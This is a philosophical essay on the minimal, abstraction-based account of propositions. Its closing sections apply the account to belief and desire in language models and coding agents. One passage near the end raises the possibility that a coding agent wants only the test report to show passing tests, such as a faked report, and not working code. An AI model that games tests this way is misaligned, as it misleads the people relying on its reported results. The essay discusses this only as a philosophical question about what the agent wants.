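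A defender of inheritance can reply that the proposition doesn't have to act on Carla, because she only has to grasp it. But something must make this the proposition she grasps, rather than the proposition that there is beer in the cellar. Presumably it has to do with her having looked in the fridge, remembered what was there and gone to it when thirsty. Once we have that explanation, we can already explain why her state is about the fridge without appealing to the proposition. So the argument doesn't show that inheritance is impossible, only that it would explain little.

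Crane (1990), in *An Alleged Analogy Between Numbers and Propositions*, describes a wider problem about causation. Attitudes seem to be both causes and relations to abstract objects, but relations to abstract objects do not seem able to cause anything. Crane hopes to reconcile these claims, and thinks this requires an account of the causally effective properties that make it true that a thinker is related to a proposition. On the minimal account, those will be the properties that make a physical state represent what it does, but the account does not include a theory of them. Its defenders expect a theory that appeals to causal relations between thinkers and their surroundings, as Fodor and Ruth Millikan have proposed, but they would also accept one based on conscious experience, so long as it does not rely on propositions.

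Soames, Hanks and King also reject inheritance, since they use what thinkers and speakers do to explain how propositions represent. *Propositions On The Cheap* objects to Soames and Hanks that a type need not share the properties of its instances. For example, the type of being a red thing is not itself red. The paper's more basic doubt is whether propositions need to represent at all if mental states represent without their help.

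### What is essential to a proposition

Philosophers often say that a mental state has its content essentially. This is trivially true of types of state, because the belief that Carla snores would not be that type of belief if it had a different content. It is not true of token states, which are particular states of particular thinkers. If Oscar's belief that Carla snores is a pattern of activity in his neurons, for example, the same pattern would represent nothing in a petri dish.

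Buchanan and Grzankowski think that if a token mental state m has the proposition P as its content, then it is essential to P that it is m's content. They allow that m might have represented something else or nothing, but given that Oscar's state does represent Carla as snoring, the proposition that Carla snores could not have failed to be its content. They compare this to a common view about parents and children, on which Rosa did not have to have a daughter, but her daughter Carla could not have had a different mother.

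This essentiality thesis distinguishes propositions from labels. A librarian could have given a book on snoring a different shelf number without changing what the book is about. If propositions were like shelf numbers, the proposition that Carla snores could have been the content of beliefs about pugs. Any theory of propositions must therefore explain why they are not just conventional labels.

On the classical theorist's explanation, having an attitude means representing what some proposition represents, so a state that represents Carla as snoring can only have as its content a proposition that represents her as snoring. *Propositions On The Cheap* offers a parallel explanation without assuming that propositions represent anything, but concedes in a note that neither explanation strictly proves the thesis. Each shows only that a state with certain representational features must have a certain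 content. Both sides still have to defend as plausible the further claim that this necessity comes from the nature of the proposition.

### How an attitude can relate a thinker to something that does not represent

A theory of attitudes can vary both the thing to which a thinker is related and the relation, so it need not assume, as the classical explanation does, that an attitude connects a state and a proposition that represent the same thing. Suppose that Mary hopes that Kristin swims. If the proposition is the set of worlds in which Kristin swims, we can define hoping as being in a hoping state that represents the world as being the way that all the worlds in the set are. If the proposition is the pair ⟨Kristin, SWIMMING⟩, we can define hoping as being in a hoping state that represents the first member as having the second. On either definition, anyone who hopes that Kristin swims must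 represent her as swimming, although neither the set nor the pair represents anything.

We can choose almost any object if we define the relation to suit it. If we reverse the pair, we only have to reverse the definition. Buchanan and Grzankowski show that we can even use the act type of predicating *not* being a dog of Fido for someone who represents Fido as a dog, if we define the relation so that it cancels the negation. Nobody would want to use such a theory, but it would describe what thinkers represent as accurately as Soames's does.

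This freedom creates a problem that the philosopher Paul Benacerraf made famous for numbers. Mathematicians can identify the number 3 with the set {∅, {∅}, {∅, {∅}}} or with {{{∅}}}, and nothing in arithmetic favours one over the other. Propositions face the same problem because the order of a tuple is arbitrary. Mary can think about the proposition that there is no largest prime number and believe that it is exceedingly plausible, but which of the candidates is she thinking about?

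One might answer that the phrase "the proposition that there is no largest prime number" refers partially to each of them. According to *Arbitrary reference, numbers, and propositions*, it refers to just one, fixed arbitrarily, and we cannot know which. Buchanan and Grzankowski answer that Mary is thinking about none of them, because sets and tuples are only models of propositions, and a model of a proposition is no more a proposition than a wooden model of a bridge is a bridge. Schiffer, in *Cognitive Propositions*, takes the same view of tuples. Buchanan and Grzankowski add that every workable model assigns the same object to two states exactly when the states are alike in what they represent.

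### The sameness principle

They express this common feature in a principle that they call PC. For any possible token mental states m₁ and m₂,

C(m₁) = C(m₂) if and only if m₁ and m₂ represent exactly the same things in exactly the same way,

where C(m) is the propositional content of m, and the things represented are objects, properties and relations.

PC follows even from the classical idea that a state represents the same as its proposition. Suppose that two states, m₁ and m₂, represent exactly the same but have different propositions as their contents. If different propositions represent differently, at least one of the states must represent something different from its proposition, which contradicts the classical idea. If instead the states have the same proposition but represent differently, at least one of them must again differ from its proposition. A similar argument works for sets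 and tuples once we pair them with suitable relations. *Propositions On The Cheap* therefore treats PC as common ground that no party to the dispute should reject.

PC has the same form as a principle that Frege discussed in 1884, according to which the direction of line A is the direction of line B if and only if A and B are parallel. Someone who can tell when lines are parallel but has never heard of directions can learn from this principle what directions are. The two rails of a straight railway track have the same direction because they are parallel, and their being parallel doesn't depend on a prior relation to a direction. In the same way, two beliefs have the same propositional content because they represent the same. Anyone who accepts that there are parallel lines can infer that there are directions, and anyone who accepts that some mental states represent can likewise infer that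 there are propositions. The ease of this inference is why the paper's title includes the word "cheap".

But PC could be true and still leave out part of what propositions are. The minimal account therefore needs a stronger claim, which it takes from Gideon Rosen and Stephen Yablo. Their *Solving the Caesar Problem* (2020) treats principles like Frege's as real definitions, which characterise the essential nature of a thing rather than the meaning of a word. If Frege's principle is a real definition, there is nothing more to being a direction than what follows from it. Buchanan and Grzankowski make the same claim for PC. On their view, philosophers will never discover that propositions are really sets, facts or acts, because propositions have no hidden nature of the kind that allowed chemists to discover what water is made of.

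The phrase "in exactly the same way" leaves open how finely propositions are distinguished. Suppose Sara, who believes that Hesperus is bright, comes to believe that Phosphorus is bright too, still without realising that both are Venus. If only the objects and properties matter to what a state represents, her two beliefs represent the same thing, and PC yields one proposition. If it also matters how she thinks of the planet, PC yields two. The dispute between Russellians and Fregeans thus becomes a dispute about how mental states represent. Sbardolini's *Semantic Abstractionism* presents another theory that defines propositions by an abstraction principle. The theory is hyperintensional, meaning that it can distinguish propositions that are true in all the same possible worlds.

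Moving the dispute may not be progress. Buchanan and Grzankowski point out that we can understand what a direction is even when it is hard to tell whether two lines are parallel. The comparison is imperfect because surveyors who disagree about two lines usually agree about what would make them parallel, while Russellians and Fregeans disagree about what it takes for two thoughts to represent in the same way. PC does not help to settle that. Still, it seems better to look for the answer in Sara, who treats the two names differently, than in an abstract object.

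### Two ways of sorting the same states

PC tells apart what people believe or want, but it does not tell apart believing and wanting. For that the account needs a second relation between states. Two states stand in the same-content relation if they represent exactly the same, and in the same-attitude relation if they are states of the same kind, such as two beliefs or two desires. Consider six token states of three programmers who are working on the same program and taking part in a quiz:

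| State | Whose state it is | Kind of attitude | What it represents |
|---|---|---|---|
| s₁ | Sara's | Belief | The Eiffel Tower is in Paris |
| s₂ | Tom's | Belief | The Eiffel Tower is in Paris |
| s₃ | Ines's | Desire | The Eiffel Tower is in Paris |
| s₄ | Sara's | Belief | The tests pass |
| s₅ | Tom's | Desire | The tests pass |
| s₆ | Ines's | Desire | The tests pass |

Ines wants the tower to be in Paris because that was her answer in the quiz. The tests must be the same ones on the same occasion, since otherwise s₄, s₅ and s₆ would differ in content even though the same words describe them.

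The same-content relation sorts these states into {s₁, s₂, s₃} and {s₄, s₅, s₆}, and the same-attitude relation sorts them into {s₁, s₂, s₄} and {s₃, s₅, s₆}. Both are equivalence relations. Every state is related to itself; if one state is related to another, the second is related to the first; and if one state is related to a second and the second to a third, the first is related to the third. Each relation therefore puts every state in exactly one class.

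We can now abstract twice. From the same-content classes we obtain two propositions, that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris and that the tests pass. From the same-attitude classes we obtain two attitudes, believing and wanting. If A(s) is the attitude of a state s, then a thinker x bears the attitude F to the proposition p if and only if x is in some state s such that

A(s) = F and C(s) = p.

Tom wants the tests to pass because he is in s₅, which is in both the class of desires and the class of states that represent the tests as passing. None of the six states is a belief of Tom's in that content class, so the table doesn't make it true that he believes that the tests pass. Sara and Tom share a belief about the tower because s₁ and s₂ fall into the same class on both sortings.

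The six states only illustrate the method. Each full class contains every possible state that represents the same thing, including states of people who will never exist. The table also assumes that we can tell beliefs from desires. According to *Propositions On The Cheap*, we might do this by a state's role in the thinker's mental life, by its internal constitution or by what it is like to be in it. The minimal account is neutral between these options, so someone who accepts it still needs a theory of believing and wanting.

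### Truth, entailment and parts in a derivative sense

If propositions do not represent, it may seem that they cannot be true or false, or serve as the premises of arguments. Defenders of the minimal account reply by comparing propositions to a type of truck. People say that the Ford F-150, a large pickup, is difficult to park. Taken literally, this is odd, because the F-150 is a type, and nobody can park a type. But everyone understands that the individual trucks are difficult to park, and saying the same of the type is harmless.

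Truth works similarly. A proposition is true only in the sense that the world matches the states from which we abstracted it. The proposition that the tests pass is true if and only if the world is as s₄, s₅, s₆ and all other states with that content represent it. If the tests pass, Sara's belief is true and the desires of Tom and Ines are satisfied.

The account defines entailment in the same way. Let p be the proposition that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris and q the proposition that something is in Paris. Then q follows from p because, for any possible states m₁ with content p and m₂ with content q, if the world is as m₁ represents it, it must also be as m₂ represents it. Someone can be in m₁ without being in m₂, so this definition does not imply that people believe whatever follows from their beliefs. That implication was a serious problem for the view that propositions are sets of possible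 worlds.

The account also allows propositions to have parts in a derivative sense. We can say that the Eiffel Tower is a constituent of p if we mean only that every state with the content p represents the tower. This does not raise the unity problem, because nothing has to hold the tower and the city together within the proposition. The states from which we abstract p might have parts, but Buchanan and Grzankowski see no reason to infer that p has them too.

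A sentence expresses a proposition if, roughly, someone who uttered it literally would conventionally indicate a belief with that content. On the usual view of attitude reports, the clause "that the tests pass" refers to a proposition. Buchanan and Grzankowski doubt this and claim only that the clause helps to characterise, completely or in part, how the subject's state represents things as being. A description can pick out a proposition without characterising the state at all. If someone tells you that Carla believes Oscar's favourite proposition, you may have no idea how she takes the world to be.

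Schiffer would question whether any of this is necessary. He thinks that propositions have their truth conditions essentially, and that this needs explaining only if it also needs explaining how sets can have members. He adds an argument from Gary Ostertag that the property of being blue applies to all and only blue things, and it would be strange to ask how it does so. If properties can apply to things by their nature, why can't propositions be true or false by theirs? This is a good reply to those who claim that only an account based on acts or language can make sense of propositions. It is less effective against the minimal account, which does not depend on Schiffer being wrong. If truth in the derivative sense is enough for logic and psychology, we have no reason to also ascribe more basic truth conditions to propositions, even if they would not be mysterious.

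### Circularity and possible states

PC would be useless as a definition if "represent exactly the same" just meant "have the same propositional content". The minimal account's defenders reply that we can describe how a state represents without mentioning propositions. Following Ian Rumfitt, they note that we can say "Oscar, Carla believes, snores" without a "that" clause, but this only shows that English grammar is flexible. Their better reply borrows from the act theorists. Two states represent exactly the same if being in either would require a thinker to predicate the same properties and relations of the same objects in the same way. This explanation mentions objects, properties, relations and predicating, but not propositions.

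The borrowed explanation works best for simple thoughts. Suppose someone thinks that Putin is in Washington or Obama is in Moscow. Schiffer asks which object this person represents, and what property they represent it as having. Soames suggests that we can describe them as representing everything as being such that Putin is in Washington or Obama is in Moscow. Schiffer finds this implausible because "everything" includes Schiffer's left ear, which the thinker has never heard of. A minimalist who relies on predication has to answer this objection. One who relies on the roles of states in reasoning may have an easier time, because someone who thinks that at least one of the two claims is true and someone who thinks that both are will draw different conclusions on learning that Putin is in Moscow. Both explanations are incomplete, but neither is obviously circular.

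In 1992, Christopher Peacocke considered an account based on PC and quickly rejected it because of a dilemma. If m₁ and m₂ range only over actual mental states, there will be too few propositions, because nobody has ever thought most of what could be thought. If they range over all possible mental states, Peacocke argued, we need propositions to say which states are possible. Buchanan and Grzankowski let them range over possible states and deny that this requires propositions. If causal relations, functions or something similar determine what an actual state represents, the same kinds of fact would determine what a merely possible state would represent.

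This reply is reasonable, but not everyone can use it. Philosophers who hold that possible worlds are constructed from propositions cannot then explain propositions in terms of what thinkers in those worlds represent. The reply also works only if every proposition is the content of some possible mental state. Anyone who believes that there are truths no possible thinker could grasp must give up either that belief or the minimal account.

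### Matching contents across thinkers

The idea of introducing propositions as Frege introduced directions comes from Hartry Field, who thought propositions would be harmless if we ascribed nothing further to them. Yet Field would probably reject the minimal account. In *Egocentric Content* (2017) he favours an approach to content that begins from each person's own terms, and he explains why it is almost impossible to be wrong in saying "'dogs' as I use it means dogs". His doubt about PC is whether there is any determinate relation of having exactly the same content between different people's states.

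Field has two reasons for this doubt. One comes from W. V. Quine, who argued that translation between very different languages, or between people with very different background theories, may have no single correct answer. Suppose that a sailor in 1600 who takes whales to be fish and a marine biologist today both believe that whales live in the sea. It is not obvious whether they represent whales in exactly the same way, or what would settle the question. Field's other reason is that in ordinary life we seem to care only whether contents are approximately the same. But approximate sameness is not an equivalence relation, so it cannot sort states into the separate classes that PC requires. For example, each generation since 1600 may have thought of whales in approximately the same way as the one before it, although the first and the last did not.

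*Propositions On The Cheap* responds to the Quinean worry by suggesting that "represents exactly the same" may be vague, as "bald" is. We could then use supervaluation, which means sorting the states separately under each acceptable way of making the phrase precise, and counting a claim as true if it is true on every sorting. The paper does not work out the details, and the method helps only if the unclear cases are at the margins. If Quine was right that rival translations could fit all the evidence and still disagree throughout, perhaps few claims that two people share a belief would be true on every acceptable sorting.

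Buchanan and Grzankowski reply to the point about approximation that we can make sense of similar contents only if we already understand what it would be for contents to be exactly the same. That may be so, but understanding exact sameness does not guarantee that any two people ever have exactly the same content. If no two people do, PC will still deliver propositions, but Sara and Galileo will not strictly believe the same one when they both believe that the earth moves. Buchanan and Grzankowski are willing to allow that similarity justifies our ordinary ascriptions. This concession seems right, and it is important because it means that a report can be acceptable even if the proposition the speaker has in mind is not exactly the content of the subject's state.

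Transitivity can also fail within one person. *The Metaphysics of Mental Files* (Prosser 2020) discusses the idea that people think of an object using a mental file of information about it, and notes that files can merge or split. Suppose Sara has one file for Hesperus and another for Phosphorus, and merges them when she learns that they are the same planet. The merged file seems to continue each of the old ones. But if it presents Venus in the same way as both old files did, then they must have presented it in the same way as each other, and they did not. A Russellian minimalist can ignore this, but a Fregean one must explain why the merged file is not the same as both.

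A less ambitious account might avoid some of these difficulties. In *Objects of thought*, Rumfitt agrees that propositions exist only if something determines when they are identical or distinct. He argues that such conditions may exist for the beliefs and sayings that people put forward as premises and conclusions in deductive arguments. Here it matters a great deal whether two people mean the same thing, because if they don't, an argument may appear valid only because of an ambiguity.

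### Doubts about abstraction

Some philosophers distrust all principles of this form. Frege himself saw that the principle about directions determines whether the direction of one line is the direction of another, but not whether the direction of a line is Julius Caesar. Hale and Wright (2001), in *To Bury Caesar*, discuss this Caesar problem for directions and for numbers, where the worry is that Caesar might be the number 3. PC has the same gap, because it applies only to things we already describe as the content of some state.

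The appeal to real definition is supposed to rule out identifying directions or propositions with other kinds of things. If a direction has no nature beyond what Frege's principle gives it, then Caesar cannot be a direction, because he was by nature a human being. Similarly, a proposition cannot be a set of worlds, because a set has its members essentially and PC does not mention members. But this answer assumes that there are things with such minimal natures, and a critic who doubts that there are propositions will doubt this too.

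Another worry is that writing down a principle seems too easy a way to bring things into existence. In 1902, Russell showed that a similar principle in Frege's logic, about the extensions of concepts, led to a contradiction. Buchanan and Grzankowski think that PC is consistent and implies nothing new about anything except propositions. There is some reason to agree. Frege's principle required a different object for every way of collecting objects, and there are always more ways of collecting objects than there are objects. PC sorts token states into classes, and there cannot be more of these classes than there are states. The harmless principle about directions is similar in this respect.

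This shows only that nothing is wrong with supposing that propositions exist, not that they do. Those who want more can turn to *Abstraction and grounding*, in which deRosset and Linnebo use grounding, the relation in which one fact holds because of another, to develop the view that abstract objects are metaphysically "cheap". Those who remain unconvinced can still use PC. They can call anything that satisfies PC a proposition, so that sets and tuples both qualify. Or they can deny that there are propositions and treat every statement about them as shorthand for a statement about classes of states that represent the same. On either option, Sara and Tom still count as sharing a belief about the tower, for the same reason as before.

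### Pleonastic propositions, measurement and sentences

Other philosophers have tried to make propositions less mysterious without abstracting them from mental states. Schiffer's theory in *The Things We Mean* (2003) is the closest to the minimal account. He starts from inferences that seem to introduce a new thing without adding information. For example, we can infer "It is true that Fido is a dog" from "Fido is a dog", and then infer "The proposition that Fido is a dog is true". The last sentence mentions a proposition, unlike the first, but nobody who accepts the first could reasonably reject the last. Schiffer describes such inferences as getting something from nothing, and he calls propositions pleonastic because these inferences are enough to guarantee that propositions exist.

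Despite the resemblance, Schiffer has said that he is not an abstractionist. He takes propositions to be vague objects that neither need nor can have a general criterion of identity like PC. This makes his theory less vulnerable to Field's doubt, because it does not require an exact relation of sameness between the contents of different thinkers. But it also means that he cannot say in general when two people believe the same thing. *Propositions On The Cheap* objects that something must make even a vague object that object and not another. Schiffer could reply that this is true of mountains too, and that geographers manage without a principle that settles exactly where one mountain ends and the next begins.

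Schiffer and the minimalists nevertheless agree about how propositions are useful. In *Cognitive Propositions*, Schiffer describes them as a way of indexing states of mind by their logical relations. For example, the proposition that there is no need to go shopping follows from the propositions that there is beer in the fridge and that if there is beer in the fridge, there is no need to go shopping. Believing the last two tends to cause someone to believe the first, so we can predict what they will do by reasoning about the propositions.

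Indexing is also central to a third approach, which treats ascribing a belief as like measuring a physical quantity. Robert Matthews, who has developed this approach at length, traces it in *Measurement‐Theoretic Accounts of Propositional Attitudes* (2011) to work by Paul Churchland, Field, Stalnaker, Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson in the late 1970s and early 1980s. If a bag of sugar weighs 1 kilogram, we can describe it as standing in the relation of weighing-in-kilograms to the number 1. But nobody thinks the number is part of what gives the bag its weight or helps it tip a scale. The number is useful because relations between numbers correspond to relations between weights. For example, a bag assigned the number 2 balances two bags each assigned the number 1. In the same way, we might use propositions to describe beliefs without supposing that believing is really a relation to anything.

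Crane objects that the analogy fails because beliefs have no units. The same bag weighs 1 kilogram or about 2.2 pounds, so the number we assign to it depends on an arbitrary choice of unit. But if we assign a different proposition to Carla's belief, we describe a different belief. Crane concludes that believing is more like being someone's son, which is a genuine relation, than like having a weight. Similarly, Buchanan and Grzankowski reject the measurement view because they think it conflicts with the essentiality thesis.

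Joseph Melia replied to Crane that the choice of proposition is sometimes arbitrary too, as with the order of a Russellian tuple. Crane (1992), in *Numbers and Propositions*, accepts the example but distinguishes the tuples from the role they play. Tuples that differ only in order play the same role, so choosing between them cannot change which role a belief requires. By contrast, the choice between kilograms and pounds remains even after mathematicians have agreed on which sets to use as numbers.

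The distinction brings Crane close to the minimal account, on which a proposition is what all the possible occupants of such a role have in common. It also means that a defender of the measurement view would have to show that different assignments of propositions can fit the same thinker equally well, rather as kilograms and pounds can both measure the same object. If Quine was right about translation, two interpreters might assign different propositions to Carla's beliefs throughout, with compensating differences elsewhere, and predict her behaviour equally well. So the choice between the measurement view and the minimal account depends on whether the facts about a thinker determine what each of the thinker's states represents. Field's doubt depends on the same question.

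Those who want to avoid propositions can say that reports relate thinkers to sentences. Crane thinks the comparison with measurement works much better here. If Alf believes that snow is white, an English speaker can index his belief by the sentence "Snow is white" and a French speaker by "La neige est blanche", and neither sentence is more truly the object of his belief. The sentence is in the language of the person describing the belief, so the believer doesn't have to speak that language. We can use an English sentence to say what a baby wants, just as we can weigh a stone in pounds.

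Sentences do not solve the causal problem, because a sentence type is as abstract as a proposition and can't move Alf's arms either. They are also less independent of propositions than they seem. The English and the French sentence index the same belief only because one translates the other, so the theory needs an account of when two sentences have the same meaning. Field has suggested that we might abstract propositions from classes of sentences with the same meaning, or from their counterparts in the mind. According to *Propositions On The Cheap*, Anthony Wrigley has shown that any attempt to abstract propositions from linguistic items faces serious difficulties. Even if someone overcame them, the result would depend on sameness of meaning across speakers, and Field's doubt applies to that as much as to PC.

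## What the minimal account settles for language models and what it leaves open

Buchanan and Grzankowski developed the minimal account with people in mind, and *Propositions On The Cheap* does not discuss language models. Applying the account to them is an inference, though a fairly direct one, since PC covers all possible mental states, whatever they are made of.

Grzankowski has since come close to making the application himself. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) describe a lean kind of belief called F-belief, after Fodor. A system F-believes a proposition if it has an internal state that has the proposition as its content and plays the causal role that everyday psychology gives to beliefs. Their working hypothesis is that language models can have such states and sometimes do. They do not use PC to explain what "has the proposition as its content"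 means, but it would fit there. With PC added, a model would F-believe that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris if it had an internal state that played the role of a belief and represented exactly what Sara's belief about the tower represents.

### What drops out

On the classical view, a model that believes that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris must grasp an abstract object that represents the tower as being there. A sceptic could reasonably ask how a machine could grasp such an object by multiplying matrices. On the minimal account, nobody has to answer this question, for the model or for Sara. If the model is in a belief state that represents the tower as being in Paris, it thereby believes the proposition, just as a rail has a direction without first having to grasp one.

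The proposition also needs no parts, except in a derivative sense. Even that sense requires the model's state to be about the tower, but this does not mean that one piece of the state must stand for the tower and another for Paris. The proposition does not have to represent anything either, so doubts about how an abstract object could represent are no reason to doubt that a model has beliefs.

Another worry is that neural networks process continuous vectors. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) finds that this fits poorly with Robert Brandom's theory, which uses discrete propositions and explains meaning by the inferences that people draw. The minimal account does not face the same difficulty. The angles of lines vary continuously, but every line has exactly one direction. Continuous patterns of activation could likewise fall into separate classes according to what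 they represent, though their continuity does not settle whether they do.

### What remains is a state that represents

PC assigns contents only to states that represent, just as Frege's principle assigns directions only to lines. If nothing in a model represents anything, PC assigns it no beliefs or desires. Both of our reports therefore presuppose that the model is in a state with content.

Finding a particular pattern of activations in a language model would not be enough to establish what the model represents. Oscar's neurons would represent nothing in a petri dish, and the same activations copied into a network with different weights might represent something else or nothing. A theory of content has to explain what makes the difference. According to Chalmers, most such theories appeal to information, use, or both. On an information principle, a state represents the Eiffel Tower as being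 in Paris if it occurs under the right conditions when the tower is there. On a use principle, it does so if it guides the system's further processing and behaviour accordingly, for example by leading the system to recommend a flight to Paris. Information seems to work better for perception and use for abstract ideas like democracy, but use often doesn't determine what a state represents. The minimal account is compatible with either kind of principle.

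The minimal account is also compatible with a model's states being only about words. A network that predicts text might represent only that "Paris" is likely to follow "The Eiffel Tower is in". That content differs from what Sara believes, so under PC it is a different proposition. Chalmers thinks that language models can represent at least the structure of the non-linguistic world, and that they arguably inherit the meanings of the words they use. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* holds that their output conveys nothing about the structure of the world, and that truth and meaning emerge only in their exchanges with people or other machines. If so, the belief report may be false of the model considered alone, even if its answers are sensible.

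*Three frameworks for AI mentality* (2026) makes a tentative case for ascribing belief-like and desire-like states to language models while setting aside most questions about content. But it concedes that a firm claim about any particular system would need a theory of content and an argument that the system satisfies it. The minimal account also needs both to support such a claim.

It also matters which thing is supposed to be in the state. Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, points out that a language model in the strict sense is a function from sequences of tokens to probabilities, and does nothing until someone embeds it in a larger system such as a chatbot. He accepts talk of the knowledge encoded in the bare model but finds it misleading to speak of the beliefs of something completely passive. A mathematical function is not in any states, so the subject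 of our reports has to be at least a physical system that implements it. Shanahan's point suggests that the subject should be the larger system. That seems right for the desire report, since a network that isn't connected to any tests can't do anything to make them pass.

### Must each belief be a separate item?

The word "state" has two senses. It can mean a condition of a whole object, as when a pane of glass is fragile although no piece of the glass is its fragility. It can also mean containing a separable part, as when a filing cabinet holds a guidebook that someone can take out. If beliefs have to be states in the second sense, a system without separable parts for them has no beliefs.

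Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, argued that people ordinarily do think of beliefs in roughly this way. On their view, common sense is committed to "propositional modularity", the claim that attitudes are functionally discrete states that have meanings and cause behaviour and other attitudes. Henry, for example, may wake from a nap having forgotten only that his car keys are in the refrigerator. Alice may have two reasons to go to her office, to send some e-mail and to talk to her research assistant, but go only because of the second.

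They then trained a small neural network, Network A, to classify sixteen propositions, such as that dogs have fur, as true or false. It had sixteen input units, four hidden units and one output unit. Training stopped once the output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one. The network also generalised, classifying "Cats have legs" as true and "Cats have scales" as false although neither was in its training set. But the information about all sixteen propositions was spread over the same connections, and every answer depended on many of them at once. Network A therefore has no node that a researcher could delete to remove just one proposition, unlike an older kind of model that stores each proposition at its own node in a diagram. Ramsey and colleagues concluded that it makes no sense to ask whether Network A's representation of one particular proposition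 helped to cause an answer.

Network B learned the same propositions and one more. Its weights differed from Network A's in many places, and no identifiable group of differences corresponded to the extra proposition. Both networks stored the information that dogs have fur, as would countless others. Ramsey and colleagues held that these networks share no feature that a theory of connections and weights could describe. They argued that if human memory works like this, there are no beliefs, just as there is no caloric, the fluid that scientists once believed to be heat.

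Critics replied that the networks were toy models that would not scale up. This did not affect Ramsey and colleagues' claim, which was only that if human memory is like Network A, there are no beliefs. Language models have since made the critics' reply much weaker, because they also store information in weights set by training and answer questions about far more propositions than Network A's sixteen.

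A better reply questions the step from "beliefs are not as common sense describes them" to "there are no beliefs". Ramsey and colleagues observe that Copernicus and Galileo showed that Ptolemy was badly wrong about the planets, not that there were none. They know of no general rule for telling such cases from the case of caloric, and say that the decision is a judgement call. Stich later summarised the argument as showing that certain networks are incompatible with the common-sense conception of attitudes. Common sense could still be right about beliefs in general and wrong about how separate they are. Common sense may not even be committed to the separateness that the argument requires. *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* notes that arguments of this kind presuppose that everyday psychology is a theory that postulates beliefs. Someone who thinks that people use belief reports to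 describe patterns of conduct can reject the argument by denying this presupposition.

The claim that networks like A and B have nothing in common is also doubtful. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* draws a comparison with sight. Vertebrates and insects detect light with different cells, whose electrical responses go in opposite directions, but both see. Biologists find what their eyes have in common by describing them more abstractly. Networks A and B might similarly share the property of representing dogs as having fur. Ramsey and colleagues could object that this merely restates what needs explaining. That would be fair if the property didn't help us predict what the networks do, but it lets us predict that both will accept "Dogs have fur", which nobody could easily read off a list of their weights.

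Whether a network can lose or change one belief at a time is partly an empirical question. *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (2021) tests whether changing one of a model's beliefs also changes the beliefs that follow from it and leaves unrelated ones unchanged, as it should. This tests for something like Henry's forgetting without assuming that each belief has its own node. The GPT-J experiment described earlier suggests that information in a language model can be more localised than in Network A, since altering one middle layer made the model place the tower in Rome in several of its answers. But a layer is not a single belief, and Chalmers notes that the method seems to pick out words more than concepts, with "cheese" and "fromage" handled quite separately.

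The case is clearer for language agents, which store representations in ordinary language and use them to decide what to do. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that these agents have beliefs and desires in Fodor's sense. If a coding agent reads its goals from a file before each step, someone can delete the line "make the tests pass" without changing the others. The agent could therefore satisfy propositional modularity even if the network inside it did not.

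PC assigns one content to each state. If all of Network A's weights together made up a single state, its content would presumably be everything the network had learned, and someone who merely believes that dogs have fur would not share it. A minimalist who wants to credit the network with separate beliefs therefore has to allow the same weights to underlie several states. Being disposed to accept "Dogs have fur" can be one state and being disposed to reject "Cats have scales" another, just as one pane of glass can be both fragile and transparent. PC is compatible with states of this kind.

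A difficulty about causes remains. The argument against inheritance assumed that attitudes cause actions, and Alice's case shows why dispositions may be too coarse to identify which attitude caused an action. If she had not wanted to talk to her assistant, she might have gone to the office anyway to send her e-mail. So we can't tell which desire moved her just by asking what she would have done without one of them. The same problem arises when a coding agent is disposed both to make tests pass and to please its user, and editing a file would do both. If the two dispositions have no separate basis inside the agent, there may be no fact about which one led to the edit. It could still be true that the agent wants the tests to pass. A defender of separable states can insist that a desire must be able to cause action on its own, but that is a claim about desire, and nothing in PC supports it.

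### Can a model share a person's belief exactly?

Field's doubt about exact sameness of content is more serious for a language model, because the model may have learned about the Eiffel Tower only from text, while Sara has stood under it.

Much depends on how finely propositions are distinguished. For a Russellian minimalist, it doesn't matter how Sara and the model each came to represent the tower and the city. A Fregean minimalist also requires that Sara and the model think of the tower and the city in the same way, which is a harder standard to meet.

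A system's surroundings may also affect the content of its beliefs. Hilary Putnam imagined a Twin Earth where a superficially identical substance, XYZ, takes the place of water. Many philosophers concluded that a person on Earth and a perfect duplicate on Twin Earth have different beliefs when each says "There is water in the ocean". Chalmers extends the point to artificial systems. If two networks had identical weights, but one was trained on our texts and the other on texts from a planet with its own Paris and its own tower, they would have different beliefs on Putnam's view. Identical weights thus do not guarantee identical content, and there is no reason to require Sara and a model to have anything like identical weights in order to share content. Chalmers also recognises "narrow" content, which depends only on what is inside a system and which the two networks would share. A minimalist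 must decide which kind of content PC is about, though its mention of objects suggests the kind that depends on surroundings.

Supervaluation counts a claim as true if it holds on every acceptable standard of sameness. Would it settle the matter? Suppose the model's states are about the tower, and that there are four candidate standards, each adding something to the one before.

| Standard for sharing the belief | Sara and Tom | Sara and a blind friend | Sara and the model |
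|---|---|---|---|
| Same objects and relation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Also the same main inferences | Yes | Yes | Perhaps |
| Also experience of moving from place to place | Yes | Yes | No |
| Also able to recognise the tower by sight | Yes | No | No |

We can reject the last standard, because a blind person can share Sara's belief. The third is harder to dismiss, because perhaps nobody fully understands what it is for one thing to be in another without having moved around among things. If the third standard is acceptable, Sara and the model share the belief on some acceptable standards but not on others, so the method gives no verdict.

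The same doubt would affect every belief about where things are, and similar doubts would affect beliefs about colours, tastes and pain. So vagueness alone does not remove the difference between a person and a model trained on text.

Approximate sameness, which Buchanan and Grzankowski are willing to accept for ordinary ascriptions, works better. Someone planning a trip only needs the model to represent the tower's location similarly enough to guide travellers there. But if Sara's belief and the model's each differ slightly from the proposition a speaker has in mind, they may differ more from each other than either does from that proposition. We can still infer that there is something they both approximately believe, but not that they will agree about everything that follows from it.

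The desire report may be easier to get right in this respect. A coding agent can run the tests and read the results much as the programmer does, so its contact with them is about as direct. But it is unclear whether the agent wants the tests to pass or wants the test report to show that they pass. The programmer would notice the difference if someone faked the report. PC treats these as different contents but does not settle which one the agent's state has.

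Suppose, finally, that a model's state doesn't even approximately match any human belief. PC still assigns it a proposition, abstracted from that state and all other possible states that represent the same thing. The model might then believe something that no English sentence expresses. Chalmers takes this possibility seriously. He proposes "thought logging", a system that would keep a running record of an AI system's attitudes, and says the log may need new notation. Field's doubt is therefore mainly a reason to question whether our words capture what a model believes, and only a weak reason to deny that it believes anything.

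### Wanting the tests to pass and believing that they will

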